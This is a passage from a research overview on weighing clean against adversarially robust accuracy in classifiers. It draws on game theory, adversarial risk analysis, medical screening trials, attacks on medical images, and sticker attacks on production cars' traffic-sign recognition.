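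Running costs also affect the break-even rate. A standard network and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture cost about the same to run, so Samsinger and colleagues usually ignore the difference. The difference is harder to ignore for randomized smoothing, which may need thousands of predictions per image. If the extra computation costs 1% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, the break-even rate rises from 7.3% to 8.5%.

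### How attackers respond

A fixed ρ works for events like sensor faults, which happen equally often whichever model the operator installs. Attackers, however, can change their behaviour when a defence makes attacks less profitable.

Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender chooses a standard or a robust model while the attacker chooses whether to attack. A successful attack earns the attacker a reward, a failed one may bring a penalty, and every attempt costs something. Attacking pays if

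success rate > (cost per attempt + penalty) / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a success earns 100, an attempt costs 2 and there is no penalty for failure. Attacking is profitable whenever more than 2% of attempts succeed. The robust CIFAR-10 model stops about three quarters of attacks, but the remaining quarter earn enough for the attacker to continue. Samsinger and colleagues think most real cases look like this, because attacks are cheap and few attackers face punishment. If so, the attacker alters every reachable input, and ρ is the share of inputs that are reachable.

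The outcome changes if failed attacks carry a large penalty. With a penalty of 40, the attacker benefits only if more than 30% of attempts succeed. Attacks succeed every time against the standard model but only 24.72% of the time against the robust model, so the attacker gives up if the defender always uses the robust model. Without attacks, however, the defender would do better with the standard model, and once the defender switches, the attacks start again.

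In this situation, neither side has a single best choice, and in equilibrium both choose at random. The defender uses the standard model 7% of the time, which makes the attacker's overall success rate 30%, so the attacker neither gains nor loses by attacking. The attacker alters 7.3% of all inputs, the break-even rate at which the defender does equally well with either model. If the attacker can reach 20% of inputs, it alters a little over a third of those.

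Samsinger and colleagues doubt that real attackers and defenders would reach or stay at this equilibrium. If the defender uses the standard model slightly more often than 7% of the time, the attacker's best response is to attack every input within reach.

The example shows why a low attack rate is weak evidence that a defence is unnecessary. Suppose the operator commits to the robust model and the attacker knows it. Attacks stop, and accuracy is 93.6%. An analyst who then puts the observed ρ of zero into the break-even formula will recommend the standard model, because its clean accuracy is 99.5%. After the switch, the attacker alters the whole 20%, and accuracy falls to 79.6%. The formula requires the attack rate each model would face, but the operator can observe only the rate for the model in use.

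The game also counts any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an overview from 2018, points out that an attacker may benefit only from specific mistakes. For example, someone trying to get past face recognition into a locked building needs the system to mistake them for a person with access, rather than for another stranger. Standard robustness scores can therefore overstate how often an attack would be useful and how much incentive an attacker has to try.

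### Adversarial risk analysis

To work out the equilibrium, each side needs to know the other's costs and rewards. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Naveiro and colleagues consider it unrealistic in security. A bank doesn't know what a fraudster would earn from a given transaction or how much risk the fraudster will accept.

Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption and takes only the defender's point of view. The defender describes the attacker's possible costs, rewards and beliefs with probability distributions, then simulates many attackers by sampling from these distributions. The share of simulated attackers who choose a particular attack is the estimated probability of that attack. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) contrasts the method with conventional risk analysis, which also takes one side's point of view but can't model an opponent's strategic thinking.

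Naveiro and colleagues built a spam filter this way. When a message x′ arrives, the filter considers every original message x that a spammer could have turned into x′:

weight for spam = P(spam) × sum over x of [ P(x | spam) × P(spammer turns x into x′) ]

weight for legitimate = P(legitimate) × P(x′ | legitimate)

It then chooses the answer with the higher expected value, given these weights and the costs of the possible errors.

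Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all mail is spam, and that a message containing both "pills" and "meeting" makes up 0.1% of legitimate mail and 0.01% of unaltered spam. An ordinary filter rates this message ten times more likely to be legitimate than spam. But the same message without "meeting" makes up 1% of spam. If the defender thinks 30% of the spammers who send it would add "meeting" to get past the filter, the message's share of spam rises by 0.3 percentage points, to 0.31%. It is then about three times more likely to be spam than legitimate.

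The researchers tested the method on 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam. The filter looked for 54 words, and the attacker could add at most one of them to each spam message. Attacks considerably reduced the accuracy of an ordinary filter, mainly because it missed more spam. The filter based on adversarial risk analysis stayed above 90% accuracy. It did better on attacked mail than the ordinary filter did on unattacked mail, partly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. It assumed that spammers would rarely leave their messages unaltered, so it was less likely to classify a legitimate email as spam for resembling unaltered spam.

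The test conditions were favourable, because the simulated attacker's costs and rewards matched the averages built into the filter. The filter's accuracy fell as the researchers increased the uncertainty in its model of how the attacker expected it to respond. This expectation is especially difficult to estimate, because the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which depends on what the defender thinks the attacker will do, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping this chain when no more information is available and using a neutral assumption at that point.

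Listing every possible original message also becomes impractical for larger inputs. For disguised malware, *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) limits the calculation to a random sample of possible originals and attacks. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, move the calculation into training, where the classifier learns from simulated attacks by an adversary whose goals are uncertain. This makes the approach practical for neural networks. It resembles adversarial training, but with a range of plausible attackers instead of a single worst-case one.

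An operator can also assign probabilities to several attack rates instead of guessing a single one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that attackers will alter only one input in 100,000, and a 10% chance that they will alter 1%. The most likely rate is far below the 0.08% break-even rate for k = 100, which favours the standard model, but the average rate is 0.10%, which favours the robust one. Almost all of that average comes from the unlikely scenario, so an operator who plans only for the most likely rate can choose the wrong model.

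### What the average leaves out

Bunzel argues against combining clean and robust accuracy into a single number because any weighting hides information. An operator still has to weigh the two to choose a model, but a break-even rate can hide important differences.

A single value of k gives every error under attack the same weight, although mistaking one harmless skin lesion for another matters far less than missing a melanoma. The robust model might also prevent mostly trivial errors while making additional serious ones. A better calculation would multiply the frequency of each kind of error by the harm it causes, with and without attack, and add up the results. That requires test results for each class, not just overall accuracy.

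The answer also depends on who is harmed by the classifier's errors. In Samsinger and colleagues' game, the rewards and penalties are the defender's own. Bunzel describes how lower accuracy affects a business, such as through a worse experience for users and lost revenue. If a company pays little for the harm its errors cause others, its value of k may be 5 where the injured person's would be 5,000.

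The average can also understate the harm from rare disasters. An attack that causes a thousand errors at once, such as one altered file that gets past every copy of a malware scanner, can do more damage than a thousand unrelated errors, but the formula gives both the same weight. It also counts each attacked input once, although one attacker may try many times.

Robust training can also help with accidental image defects, so a comparison that counts only attacks favours the standard model. On Mouton and colleagues' tissue slides, the robust model was 12.5 points less accurate than the standard model on clean images but 20.9 points more accurate on degraded ones. By the same break-even arithmetic, the robust model would do better overall if more than 37% of slides were degraded, even without attacks. For retinal scans the threshold is 24%. Both thresholds are probably too low, because the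 study included no standard model trained on degraded images.

### When to use a fixed safety floor

The operator of a service that sorts holiday photos can reasonably choose a model by the expected harm from its errors. Errors are frequent and minor, and the people they affect also benefit from the service. A few months of use would give the operator decent estimates of the harm.

A fixed safety floor is a minimum that a model must meet before anyone compares average harm. For example, the operator of a secure building might require that no more than one in 1,000 altered photographs of a stranger opens the door. A floor makes more sense than an average when a single error can cause death or other irreversible harm, especially to people who never agreed to the risk. It is also useful when nobody can estimate ρ and k well enough to tell which side of the break-even rate the system is on. In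 the earlier example with k = 100, the operator would have to know whether attackers alter more than one input in 1,300, and can't learn this from a system with no history of attacks.

A model should meet a minimum standard on unaltered inputs as well as under attack. Otherwise, an operator worried about attacks could choose a model that resists them well but misses too many cancers in unaltered scans. Both minimums should apply separately to each dangerous kind of error, because a good average can hide poor performance on some classes. Among the models that meet them, the operator can choose the one with the lowest expected cost.

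The main objection to floors is that they still trade one kind of error for another. If attackers alter one input in 10,000, a floor that forces an operator to use the robust CIFAR-10 model adds about 59,000 ordinary errors for every 75 it prevents under attack. That is justified only if an error under attack is at least 780 times as bad as an ordinary one. This may be true for a door to a weapons store, but it would be hard to defend in cancer screening, where ordinary errors can also kill.

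A strict robustness requirement may also rule out every available model. Attacks within the permitted budget still succeed against the most robust CIFAR-10 model about a quarter of the time, so it would fail a requirement that at most one in 1,000 succeed. If no model meets the requirement, the operator shouldn't let a classifier make the decision alone, even if that option has the lowest expected cost.

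Checking that a classifier meets a minimum level of robustness takes many tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks succeed, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and the result covers only the kinds of attack they tried. For models fitted with certain optimization methods, *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) instead derives an upper limit on the error rate under a defined set of attacks by counting the data points that meet certain conditions. The limit holds with a confidence level chosen in advance.

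## How much accuracy can medical diagnosis give up?

Clinical trials often set minimum standards for a diagnostic system in advance. The gap between the system's results and those standards roughly shows how much accuracy it could lose and still be acceptable. Trials usually judge sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, separately from specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. The gap varies widely, even between two products that detect the same eye disease.

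### Performance goals in eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that diabetes causes, and it can lead to blindness. IDx-DR detects it in photographs that ordinary clinic staff take, without needing a doctor to read them. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, compared its results with a specialist reading centre's for 819 people with diabetes. A later product, AEYE-DS, also detects the disease. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc* (2022), an extract from the FDA record, gives its goals and its results in a trial of 531 people.

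| System and measure | Goal | Result | Result minus 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| IDx-DR, specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 87.7% |
| AEYE-DS, sensitivity | 82% | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| AEYE-DS, specificity | 87% | 91.4% | 88.4% |

A 3-point loss of sensitivity would have put IDx-DR below its goal. The other three results would still have met their goals after a 3-point loss, though AEYE-DS would have met its specificity goal only narrowly.

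To pass its trial, IDx-DR had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with 97.5% confidence. It did not formally have to reach the 85% goal. It found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. If it had missed another six of them (3%), its sensitivity would have fallen below the 85% goal, but it would still have passed because the lower confidence limit would have been about 78%.

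Even that margin depends on incomplete data, because 40 participants had no completed diagnosis from the reading centre. When Abràmoff and colleagues repeated the calculation as if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%. A further loss of 3 points would have taken that limit below 75%.

It also matters which patients the system misses. Thirty-eight of the 198 had disease that threatened their sight, and IDx-DR found 37 of them. Sensitivity for this group would fall from 97% to 82% if it included all six additional misses, but would not change if all six were milder cases.

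One argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is that the alternative is often worse. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, and fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. A system with 84% sensitivity in a family doctor's office could therefore prevent blindness. But patients it misses are falsely reassured. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the result from IDx-DR is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to return for screening in 12 months.

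### The margin in breast screening

Some trials test whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. Researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration they would accept. The new method passes if the confidence interval for the comparison stays within that margin. Researchers may accept some deterioration because the new method has other advantages, such as saving doctors' time.

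MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening, used a margin of 20%. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI software sorted the mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. This reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

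The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit had to be below 1.20, so the trial passed narrowly, even though the AI group had fewer interval cancers.

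The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. By a standard approximation, the upper limit would have stayed just below 1.20 with one more interval cancer in the AI group, but exceeded it with two more. The AI group had roughly 420 cancers in all, so a 3-point loss of sensitivity would have added about 13 interval cancers. That would have raised the upper limit to about 1.35, and the trial would have failed.

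Such a failure would have meant that the trial was too small to rule out a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate, not that AI-supported screening was worse. The two groups' interval cancer rates would have been almost equal, and sensitivity would still have been higher with AI, at 77.5% compared with 73.8% in the standard group. With the same rates and ten times as many women, the upper limit would have been about 1.11, well inside the margin. How much loss a trial can allow therefore depends on its size as well as on the harm to patients.

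### Three points among 100,000 people

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, 600 of whom have cancer. If it matches the AI group in the MASAI trial, with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5%, it detects 483 cancers, misses 117 and raises 1,491 false alarms. Losing 3 percentage points of sensitivity would add 18 missed cancers, while losing 3 points of specificity would add 2,982 false alarms, because 99,400 of the people screened do not have cancer.

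That second loss would triple the number of false alarms. The share of alarms that are real cancers would fall from about one in four to one in ten. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early analysis of MASAI, radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the standard group for further tests. Adding 3 percentage points to either rate would more than double the number of women called back. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of false positives.

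Overall accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. In this example, 18 more missed cancers lower it by 0.018 percentage points, while 2,982 more false alarms lower it by almost 3 points. A model that missed all 600 cancers but raised no false alarms would be 99.4% accurate. The accuracy gaps in papers on robust training are therefore a poor guide to how many more cancers a screening programme would miss.

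### Moving the decision threshold

Most classifiers give each scan a score and count it as positive if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, so when a robust model replaces a standard one, the operator can partly choose which kind of error increases.

As a simplified example, suppose the scores of healthy people and of people with cancer follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. A standard model detects 80.5% of cancers and raises false alarms for 1.5% of healthy people. Robust training moves the curves slightly closer together, so the model detects only 77.5% of cancers at the same false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold brings detection back to 80.5% but raises the false alarm rate to 1.94%. Among 100,000 people, this recovers the 18 lost detections and adds about 440 false alarms, or 24 per cancer. Lowering the threshold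 further, to detect 90% of cancers, would find another 57, with about 54 more false alarms for each.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what happens after a false alarm. In retinopathy screening, an eye specialist examines every referred patient, so Abràmoff and colleagues argue that false alarms do not increase the risk of unnecessary treatment. IDx-DR's specificity was also 8 points above its goal, which suggests that the developer could have given up some specificity for more sensitivity. But the developer had to lock the software and its threshold before the trial began, and the results apply only to that threshold.

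Moving the threshold helps only if the scores still separate sick people from healthy ones. If an attack gives scans that show cancer lower scores than healthy scans, no threshold gives both high sensitivity and high specificity.

### Triage, second reading and autonomous diagnosis

An autonomous system can give up the least sensitivity, because its mistakes reach the patient directly. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that no physician reviews IDx-DR's reading at the point of care, and that the manufacturer takes on the contractual liability. If IDx-DR's sensitivity fell by 3 percentage points, the clinic would miss 3 more of every 100 patients with retinopathy.

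In triage, the software's mistakes may matter less. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, so if a cancer scored lower, one radiologist still read the mammogram. In a later comparison on Norwegian mammograms, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%.

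Suppose a robust version gave the top score to 18 fewer of the 600 cancers in the earlier example, a drop of 3 percentage points. Those 18 would then have one reader instead of two. If the second radiologist would have caught one in ten of them, the programme would miss about two more cancers, rather than 18. The protection from the remaining reader disappears if the software removes apparently normal scans from the radiologists' list. The software then diagnoses those scans alone, so it needs the sensitivity of an autonomous system.

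AI can also act as an additional reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. If the AI lost sensitivity in this role, it would find fewer additional cancers, but the radiologists would still find the ones they would have found without it. If it lost 3 percentage points of specificity, the conference would have to spend time discussing up to 2,982 more healthy people for every 100,000 screened.

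### Attacks on medical images

These losses must be weighed against what an attack could do. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Attacks on all three were highly successful, with or without full access to the model.

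In another early experiment, researchers trained separate networks to recognize malignancy in lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI, then attacked them with a step-by-step search at a budget of 0.004. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 93.6% to 6.4% on MRI. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 42.9 points for CT, 35.7 for mammograms and 73.2 for MRI, but it helped less against stronger attacks.

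How much accuracy an attack removes depends on what the attacker can learn about the model. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested a malaria classifier small enough to run on a portable device. It correctly classified 97.9% of unaltered blood cell images. A white-box attack reduced its accuracy to zero, but a transfer attack reduced it only to 81%.

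Robust training does not always reduce ordinary performance much. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, adversarially trained a network that helps choose CT scanner settings. This cut the success rate of one type of attack from about 50% to 7% without compromising the network's performance. The network's task is narrower than diagnosing patients, where robust training on small public medical images lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

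#### Can an altered scan look like a real one?

Attacks that change pixels one at a time can leave patterns that no scanner would produce. Two studies from 2026 cover attacks that must also keep the altered image realistic, and their results seem to conflict.

Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, limited how far an attack could change an image's radiomic features, which are measurements of its texture and structure. Their search used only the model's outputs and tried to fool the model while keeping this distance small. When they capped the distance at 0.05, the attacks consistently had little effect. They conclude that requiring realistic radiomic features intrinsically limits attacks.

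In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw each X-ray, guided by a short text prompt containing one artificial word. They used the classifier's gradients to adjust the meaning of that word until the redrawn X-ray fooled the classifier. They tested three networks on a single condition, partial lung collapse, and then on 15 disease categories at once. The table shows the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

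| Network | One condition, unaltered | One condition, attacked | Many diseases, unaltered | Many diseases, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.389 | 0.832 | 0.488 |
| ResNet | 0.756 | 0.565 | 0.781 | 0.453 |
| EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.403 | 0.799 | 0.444 |

A clinician compared the original and altered X-rays and found the diagnosis unchanged in 95.9% of images in the single-condition test and 73.8% in the test with many diseases. More than a quarter of the images in the second test may therefore not be true adversarial examples, because the redrawing seems to have changed the visible signs of disease. Pal and colleagues also kept successful attacks for the later evaluation, which may make the attack look more reliable than it is.

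The two results can both be right. Pal and colleagues judged realism by a clinician's reading and by general measures of image similarity, and an image can pass those tests even if its radiomic features have been altered. Their attacker also had full access to the classifier, while Mahmoud and colleagues searched without gradients. One failed search is not enough to support the claim of an intrinsic limit.

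Adversarial training gave limited protection against the redrawn X-rays. When Pal and colleagues used it on EfficientNet for many diseases, the AUC under attack rose from 0.444 to 0.536, which is only slightly better than guessing and far below the 0.799 on unaltered X-rays. A hospital that gave up 3 points of sensitivity for this defence would gain little protection against this attack.

### Who would attack a diagnostic system?

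Finlayson and colleagues expect money to be the main motive for attacks. They cite an estimate that medical fraud in the United States cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals already "upcode", choosing the diagnosis codes that bring the highest payment. If insurers start requiring an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they pay, a dishonest clinic could alter scans so that the algorithm finds disease. An insurer could have a motive to make the algorithm miss disease.

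Drug trials are another target. Regulators accept some medical images as evidence that a treatment works. If software measured the response to treatment from these images, a company could slightly alter them to make its drug look more effective. The financial motive is strong, with Finlayson and colleagues citing a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval.

A fraudster could submit someone else's scan more easily than make an adversarial example, but software could detect that the scan belongs to another patient or has been submitted before. X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial example keeps the patient's own anatomy, so it would pass such a check. Medical images are also taken from standard positions and at standard exposures, so the attacker does not have to account for changing light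 and angles as an attacker on a road would.

An attacker's motive determines which errors they want. A clinic that alters scans to bill for more treatment wants false positives, so the relevant measure is specificity on altered scans from healthy people. Someone who wants to hide a patient's tumour wants false negatives, so the measure is sensitivity on altered scans from people with cancer. Robust accuracy combines specificity and sensitivity in a single figure.

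Attackers also differ in the access they need. A clinic can alter its own scans before submitting them. An outsider would have to get into the hospital's image archive or intercept the images on their way to the software, and someone with that access might find it simpler to change the diagnosis in the patient's record.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of an adversarial attack on a diagnostic classifier in clinical use. Finlayson and colleagues attacked models they built themselves, and most of their fraud scenarios depend on future uses of AI. Pal and colleagues describe malicious use as a theoretical possibility. The closest existing practice may be upcoding, which Finlayson and colleagues say is arguably already an attack on payment algorithms.

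The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that they do not happen, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary diagnostic error. Specialists often disagree about borderline scans, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that a fraudster could choose those scans, which would make the manipulation hard for even an expert to detect.

### Random corruption and new scanners

For these reasons, some researchers treat robustness in medicine mainly as a security need. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, list patient harm, disruption of hospital work and loss of trust among the possible consequences of attacks. Others give more weight to accidents. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the worst possible change to an image may be unrepresentative of medical practice,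 and that the more useful question is how often a random change causes an error. They define probabilistic robustness as

R(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

where x is an image, y its correct label, f the classifier and γ the largest change considered. Suppose that one in a million permitted changes to a scan would fool the classifier. The scan fails a worst-case test, because an attacker might find that change. Its probabilistic robustness is 99.9999%.

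A classifier's probabilistic robustness depends on which random changes the tester considers likely. Zhang and colleagues tested two networks on PathMNIST, a public collection of 107,180 small images of bowel tissue, with several kinds of artificial image defect. The smaller network classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changed colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but scored only 40.74% under motion blur. The researchers chose how strong each defect was, so the figures do not measure how often a real microscope would cause errors.

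Differences between real clinics can also reduce accuracy by more than 3 points. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test, about 10 points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that sensitivity was likely lower in the trial because the reference photographs covered more of the retina, experienced photographers took them while clinic staff took the images for the AI, and the trial selected patients less narrowly.

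Changing scanners can also reduce accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When a model was trained on images from one manufacturer or scanning protocol and tested on another, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. Developers can test for this kind of loss directly. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the maker of IDx-DR ran at eight clinics when it adapted its system to a handheld camera with lower contrast and a narrower view.

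Adversarial training is an indirect remedy for such differences, and in earlier tests it helped with artificial defects in only some kinds of medical image. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest using separate but overlapping detectors for different signs of retinopathy, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, as IDx-DR does. They cite laboratory evidence that this overlap makes such systems less sensitive to small changes in the image. Their trial measured accuracy in ordinary patients and did not test that claim against attacks.

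The case for protecting against scanner and site differences currently has better evidence than the case for protecting against attacks, because those differences already reduce accuracy. Hasan and colleagues describe an ethical dilemma between defending against theoretical attacks and giving actual patients the most accurate diagnosis. In the screening example, a robust model that lost 3 points of sensitivity on unaltered scans and gained 75 points on altered ones would find more cancers overall only if attackers altered more than about 23 of the 600 scans that show cancer. A national screening programme has no evidence of alteration on nearly that scale. An insurer that pays clinics based on an algorithm's reading of their scans has more reason to worry, because a dishonest clinic could alter every scan it submits.

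## How much accuracy can automated driving give up?

One of the few legal minimums for accuracy in driving applies to intelligent speed assistance, which shows drivers the current speed limit and reacts when they exceed it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to determine the correct limit over at least 90% of a test drive, and over at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads. A system that is correct over 95% of the distance on every road type could therefore lose 5 percentage points and still pass.

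That margin applies to a system that assists a human driver and reads undamaged signs. There seems to be no comparable legal figure for tampered signs, or for a car that brakes and steers by itself.

### What the European rule measures

The test drive normally covers 400 km, at least 15% of it in darkness, and each road type makes up at least a quarter of the route. Suppose a car drives 200 km on motorways and 100 km on each of the other two road types. If it has the right speed limit throughout the motorway section and the wrong one for 20 km on each of the other two, it is wrong for 40 km in all and just passes.

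The percentage is based on distance, so some misread signs affect it far more than others. A misread sign at short roadworks might give the wrong limit for 200 metres, or 0.05% of the drive, while a misread motorway sign might give the wrong limit for 10 km, or 2.5%. The system may also use electronic maps, which can supply the right limit when the camera gets a sign wrong. An accuracy gap measured on photographs of signs therefore poorly predicts whether a robust model would pass.

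A second test allows less error. Testers choose at least three numerical speed limit signs whose positions are not in the car's map, and the system must display every limit correctly within two seconds of passing the sign. If a system reads 97% of signs correctly and its errors are independent, it passes a three-sign test 91% of the time. At 94%, it passes 83% of the time, so losing 3 percentage points of accuracy nearly doubles its chance of failing.

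Neither test covers tampering. The requirements apply to unobstructed signs without significant damage, and the regulation gives vandalism as an example of damage. They also apply only when the car has a clear view of the sign for at least a second, in weather that doesn't hide it. A small sticker might not count as significant damage, but testers don't have to include one. A system could pass both tests and still misread every sign an attacker had altered.

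### Warnings, braking and steering

Manufacturers can choose between a system that warns the driver and one that controls the car's speed. A warning system might flash the speed limit and sound an alert for up to five seconds. The driver gets a needless warning if the system mistakes an 80 km/h sign for a 50, and a warning that comes too late if it mistakes a 50 for an 80, though in that case the driver can still see the sign. The user instructions must explain that the driver remains responsible for obeying the real limit.

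A speed control system reduces engine power and, in cars and light vans, may also apply the brakes, slowing the vehicle by up to 3 metres per second every second. If a false sign made a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway register a limit of 30 km/h, the car could slow to that speed in a little over nine seconds, with faster traffic behind it. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, but must first realize what is happening.

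The European Commission allows speed assistance to switch off when an automated system controls the car's speed, so the 90% rule sets no standard for automated driving. A self-driving car may have nobody watching the road. It could hit a hazard that its software misses, or be hit from behind if it brakes for a hazard that doesn't exist.

A small loss of accuracy per image can add up quickly. A camera that takes 20 images a second takes 72,000 an hour. If robust training made a detector report a non-existent obstacle in another 3% of images, that would be 2,160 more false obstacles an hour. A car can't brake for each of them, so its software must detect an obstacle in several images before acting. This delays the response, and at 100 km/h a car travels about 7 metres while the camera takes five images.

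Joshi, Koda and Phadke measured the trade-off between accuracy and delay in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using a system that combines answers from successive images of signs and traffic lights. Increasing the number of images from 7 to 30 improved the detection score by only 0.5% but raised the delay from 0.23 seconds to 1 second. A car moving at 100 km/h would travel another 21 metres during the added delay. They also weighted errors by severity, counting a stop signal mistaken for a go signal ten times as heavily as a slightly misread speed limit.

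### Attacks on production cars

An attacker at the roadside can't change individual pixels in a car's camera image, so most attacks on sign recognition use printed stickers or posters. A hiding attack prevents the car from recognizing a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it recognize a sign that isn't there. Researchers had shown that both could work, but mostly on academic models. Two earlier teams had each tested a single model of commercial car.

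Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They put signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove towards them at 5 mph (8 km/h). Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, which gave five functions to attack. For each function, they tried three published methods, designed the stickers for each method on two substitute models, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

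Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both against the stop sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

The published transfer rates also did not reliably predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car. When the researchers built the attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, on the right substitute model, it hid the stop sign from the vulnerable car every time.

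The low average understates the risk to owners of the vulnerable car, since two of the six attacks on its stop sign function worked every time. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer but did not publicly identify the car. They don't know why its stop sign function was vulnerable when its speed limit function was not.

Three runs per combination leave much uncertainty. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about once in 16 sets. All the tests were done at low speed on sunny afternoons. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

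The tests also covered only transfer attacks. A more determined attacker could buy the same car and try different stickers until one worked.

### How cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues suspect that sign memory partly explains the low success rate. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. Ordinary object tracking, by comparison, keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

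Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work every time the car has an opportunity to detect and store it. Faking a sign becomes easier, because one success is enough. If p₁ to pₙ are the attack's chances of success at each of n independent opportunities, then

chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

| Opportunities to detect the sign | Hiding a sign, with 90% success each time | Faking a sign, with 10% success each time |
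|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues consider two to five opportunities realistic at normal speeds, because a sign is usually visible for at least two to five seconds and the cars could store it within one second.

These opportunities are probably not independent. The sticker, the lighting and the recognition model change little as the car approaches, so an attack that works in one image will probably work in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, ten opportunities would be equivalent to one, and the attacker would hide a sign 90% of the time or fake one 10% of the time. The true rates probably lie between these figures and those in the table.

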